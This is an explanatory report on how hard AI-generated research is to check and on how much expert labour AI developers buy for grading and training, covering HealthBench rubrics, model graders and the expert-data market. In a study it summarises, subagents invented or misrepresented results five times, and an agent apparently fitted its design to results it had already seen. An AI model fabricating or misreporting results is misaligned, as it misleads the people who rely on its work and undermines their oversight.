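Many research questions have no score to compare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two questions from papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and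 $3,000 to spend on AI, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. The reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature but rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

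David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made many of its choices after seeing the results. The personality traits looked hand-picked, and one measure was potentially circular. In the other paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

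The agents were better at catching factual errors. Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which a subagent, a helper assigned work by the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent noticed all five.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts. One noted that negative results for six hand-designed statistics could not show that no advantage existed. But the AI reviews listed such fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the research. The experts contributed mainly by recognising which flaws made the papers worthless. This required people who had spent months on the same question, and the grading took days.

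The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could recognise a good one. The human reviewers may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failings appeared. Newer models may do better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that those two models and four others all fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

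### How the form of a result affects the check

Checking seems to take less expertise when the result includes everything needed to test it. The Jacobian counterexample is a list of formulas and points, so calculation is enough to check it. Checking a numerical answer to a physics problem requires a trusted answer to compare it with. Checking a proof requires a reader who knows its methods, unless someone has translated it for a proof checker. A reviewer may not be able to find the flaws in an empirical study from the study alone, because that requires knowing which data the researchers should have used or which test they should have run.

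The question's difficulty or fame matters much less, and the same question can have answers that are easy or hard to check. If the agent working on tables had built a detector, a programmer could have tried it on new data. The agent claimed instead that no such detector would work, so someone had to judge whether it had tried hard enough.

Length also matters, as Wang pointed out, but a short argument can still be wrong. The error in the prover-estimator debate theorem was in a single definition, and other researchers found it. An easy check also settles only a narrow question. Two calculations show that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but they don't show whether a result is new, whether it credits earlier work or whether it is important.

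### Why published cases are a biased sample

A few published cases can suggest this pattern but can't show how common each kind of check is. Wood warned that the unit distance result gives no information about the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Litt observed that the best autonomous results in mathematics had come from running AI on whole lists of problems, of which it solved some. Suppose a model claims 20 proofs and five are correct. If only those five are published, the model looks reliable and checking its proofs looks like little work, even though someone also had to read the other 15.

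Kirgis and colleagues describe the same problem with AI-written papers. A developer can submit many of them, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. Luck in peer review makes this worse. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

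The choice of cases can also make experts look more or less necessary than they usually are. Chandra and colleagues accepted only problems with checkable answers, and they note that physicists reach such a problem late in their work, after deciding what to ask and how to turn it into a calculation. Kirgis and colleagues chose open-ended questions. They also disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design.

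Famous problems attract scrutiny that minor lemmas and routine data analyses do not, and an error that nobody notices never becomes a case report. To estimate how often AI research needs an expert's check, researchers would have to sample results at random, including dull and abandoned ones, and have specialists examine each one whether or not anything looked wrong.

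## How much expert labour AI developers still use

The companies that supply expert labour to AI developers grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026, even though experts are expensive and hard to recruit. An hour of that labour can now support many more judgements than before, because experts often write scoring criteria that a model then applies to thousands of answers.

### The market for expert feedback

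In a 2017 experiment, one person without special training taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in under an hour. Developers now also pay physicians, lawyers, scientists and programmers to write tasks and ideal answers, grade a model's work, or draft the grading criteria. They often hire these experts through intermediaries, whose revenue roughly indicates demand for expert labour.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in July 2026 that the intermediary Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About two-thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*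 (茄子, 2026). That would be roughly $410 million in six months, or about 4 million hours of work if the average rate were $100 an hour.

Mercor's competitor Handshake has grown even faster. The Information reported that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion by spring 2026, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

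PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering attorneys that rate. But pay for professional work varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a typical rate for work in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. Mercor's contractors also include copywriters and other generalists, so its revenue overstates the amount of specialist labour.

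Developers seek out experts with long experience for some projects. According to the technology research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's GDPval test has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and the experts who helped create them had worked in their fields for 14 years on average.

### Writing the criteria once

Programmers can often test code by running it, but a financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test. Developers therefore pay professionals to define good work in detail. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows a copywriter who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and criteria for recognising a good answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

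HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations with rubrics (lists of scoring criteria) written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the criteria. Under one, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Under the other, an answer loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

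A model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total points divided by the maximum available. Suppose a rubric about a sore throat gives 7 points for the statement about antibiotics, gives 5 for advising urgent care if breathing becomes difficult, and deducts 8 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 7 out of 12, or 58%. If it also suggests leftover antibiotics, its total falls to −1.

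HealthBench took a lot of expert work. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that it has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part. Of these, 186 also made 60,896 judgements of their own to show how well a model could apply such criteria.

Once physicians have written the rubrics, people without medical training can use them. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 of HealthBench's questions into Google and assessed the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. Their coders had no clinical expertise, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 apply 41,180 of the physicians' criteria. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. At 30 seconds per criterion, the same grading would have taken a physician about 343 hours.

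The physicians' knowledge still limits what such a grader can find. The grader may not deduct points for dangerous advice that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric. Somebody also has to notice when a change in medical guidelines makes a rubric out of date.

### How well model graders match physicians

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. On a random sample of 3,000 physician judgements, Agnoli and colleagues measured a macro-F1 (the score used earlier for weak model judges) of 0.707 between the model and physicians, and 0.681 among physicians. The result can reverse with different graders and cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for several AI graders on 52 of HealthBench's cases, compared with 0.728 among physicians.

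The physicians' judgements in HealthBench cover only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations and concern matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, so the agreement scores don't show how reliably a model applies a criterion about a particular drug or disease. Experiments with model judges also found that an AI grader may share mistakes with the model it is grading.

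Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly about answers that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing cases more carefully might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but these faults explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

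In the same analysis, physicians were no more likely to agree when a case fell within their own specialty, which has some bearing on how specialised a grader must be. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they warn that this test could easily have missed a real effect.

Developers need experts again when they want to test harder work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions. Physicians wrote new criteria for each case. AI can also save some of this labour. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model drafts rubrics, physicians revise them, and the researchers extract general principles that a model can use to write rubrics for new questions. The physicians spend less time on each rubric, but they may overlook whatever the draft leaves out, as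 programmers did when they started from an AI's review.

### Turning experts' standards into an automated judge

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to capture both experts' verdicts and how they reach them. All five researchers work at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert standards, and two also have university posts. The company benefits if customers believe that AI cannot judge well without experts.

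The researchers applied their method to AI-written answers about news. They interviewed senior practitioners about example answers and wrote down the standards the practitioners applied. To rate source quality, a judge must place each cited source in one of six categories, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and say whether a state controls it. Russia's RT counts as state-controlled, but the BBC does not. The experts developed a formula that turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

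Two experts who had not helped write the standards then labelled about 150 sources independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The two experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for state control. The automated judge matched the final labels well, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.97 respectively. It also matched the experts' verdicts on political neutrality in a separate set of answers, with an F1 of 0.86.

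To find out how much the experts had contributed, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own way of rating sources. The agents received a short description of the task and some examples, but not the experts' standards or labels. They could revise their method once.

| Comparison with expert consensus | Claude with expert standards | Claude alone | Codex alone |
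|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources by quality (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Identifying bad sources (agreement beyond chance) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by sourcing (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score (0–100 scale) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

Claude alone was almost no better than chance at identifying the sources that experts considered bad. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance. But the agents received only a short description and did not know what the experts meant by a bad source. The experts counted all commercial content as bad, so an agent that rated a careful company report highly would have disagreed with them even if it had assessed the report well. A human expert given the same description might also have classified some sources differently.

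The researchers call the comparison preliminary and plan to test which parts of the expert input matter. Two useful tests would be giving a model the finished standards without any expert labels, and having non-experts write standards with AI help. If either approach matched the experts, developers could save much of the specialist labour. Even with all the expert input, the judge's ranking of whole answers correlated only 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

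Goldfarb and colleagues also want independent experts to define the standards because developers shouldn't mark their own work. This argument is about accountability and would still apply if a developer's own model judged perfectly.

### Fewer hours per judgement, more hours in total

Rubrics and automated judges reduce the expert time needed for each judgement, but a developer's total use of expert time can still rise. Suppose physicians take 8,000 hours to write a set of rubrics and would take 400 hours to grade one model's answers by hand. The rubrics save time once the developer has graded more than 20 models or versions of a model, and each further round takes almost no expert time. If the developer then commissions similar rubrics for ten other fields, it uses another 80,000 hours of expert time, which it might not have paid for if every answer had needed a human grader.

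Forum AI's finished judge works without experts, but Goldfarb and colleagues say that each new field needs its own experts, standards and topics. The interviews behind their method took several hundred hours across different fields.

The level of expertise may rise as well. A junior lawyer's corrections add little to a model that already answers routine legal questions correctly, so the remaining work tends to require more specialised people. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both come to rely more on experts to teach models new things. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has an obvious interest in that prediction, which appeared in an announcement that Mercor had raised $750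 million.

### Teaching models or supervising them

Much of this labour probably goes into making models more capable rather than catching their mistakes. Developers increasingly train models in reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and earns a reward for completing it. Epoch AI says these environments are central to how leading developers train models, and cites a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Mechanize, a company that sells such environments, says in its essay *Sweatshop data is over* that experts' unwritten knowledge is the bottleneck to further AI progress.

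If this explanation is right, spending on experts is better evidence of what models still have to learn than of who can supervise them. A lawyer who invents a realistic merger for a model to work on is teaching the model. A non-expert with a good critique model might be able to judge the model's work but could not have written the exercise.

The two purposes are hard to separate, though, because every reward depends on a judgement about whether the model did well, and developers can use the same rubric to train a model and to test it. The copywriter in iFeng's report never learned whose model the work was for or how the customer would use it. If non-experts with AI assistance could judge equally well, developers would have a strong financial reason to hire them instead of attorneys at $400 an hour. Developers still hire attorneys, which is some evidence that there is no ready substitute.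 It is not strong evidence, because even $400 an hour may be a small expense for a company spending billions on computing power.

Developers can also spend more on data than they need to. Huxiu reported in November 2026 that developers had begun to check what they gained from purchased data, for example by removing part of it and measuring the effect, and had blacklisted some suppliers whose data was disorganised. It also reported that OpenAI had stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified after a review of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

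### What would count as falling dependence

A drop in Mercor's revenue would not show that developers needed less expert labour, because they could hire the same experts directly. The Information has questioned whether the boom in these start-ups can last, partly because they have little to protect them from competitors. Better evidence would be a developer's own count of expert hours for successive models, together with proof that the quality of its judgements had not fallen. To show that judges needed less expertise, the developer could have generalists and specialists write rubrics for the same cases and check which rubrics caught more real errors. To show that it no longer needed experts at all, the developer would have to succeed in a new field without expert-written tasks, answers or rubrics.

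茄子 notes that some researchers expect reinforcement learning environments to replace human feedback in certain cases. But *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a test of 100 clinical cases that still combines automatic checks of the patient's record with rubrics for the model's reasoning.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that OpenAI's annual cost of acquiring training data would fall from $500 million to $200 million. ForkLog, a technology news site, instead reports a plan to increase spending on experts and reinforcement learning environments from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion by 2030. The two forecasts may cover different costs, and the first may rest on older documents. Neither gives the number of expert hours, so even the forecast fall would not show that OpenAI expects to depend less on experts.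 Demand for training data was still growing in late November 2026, when The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and sell to more Chinese developers.
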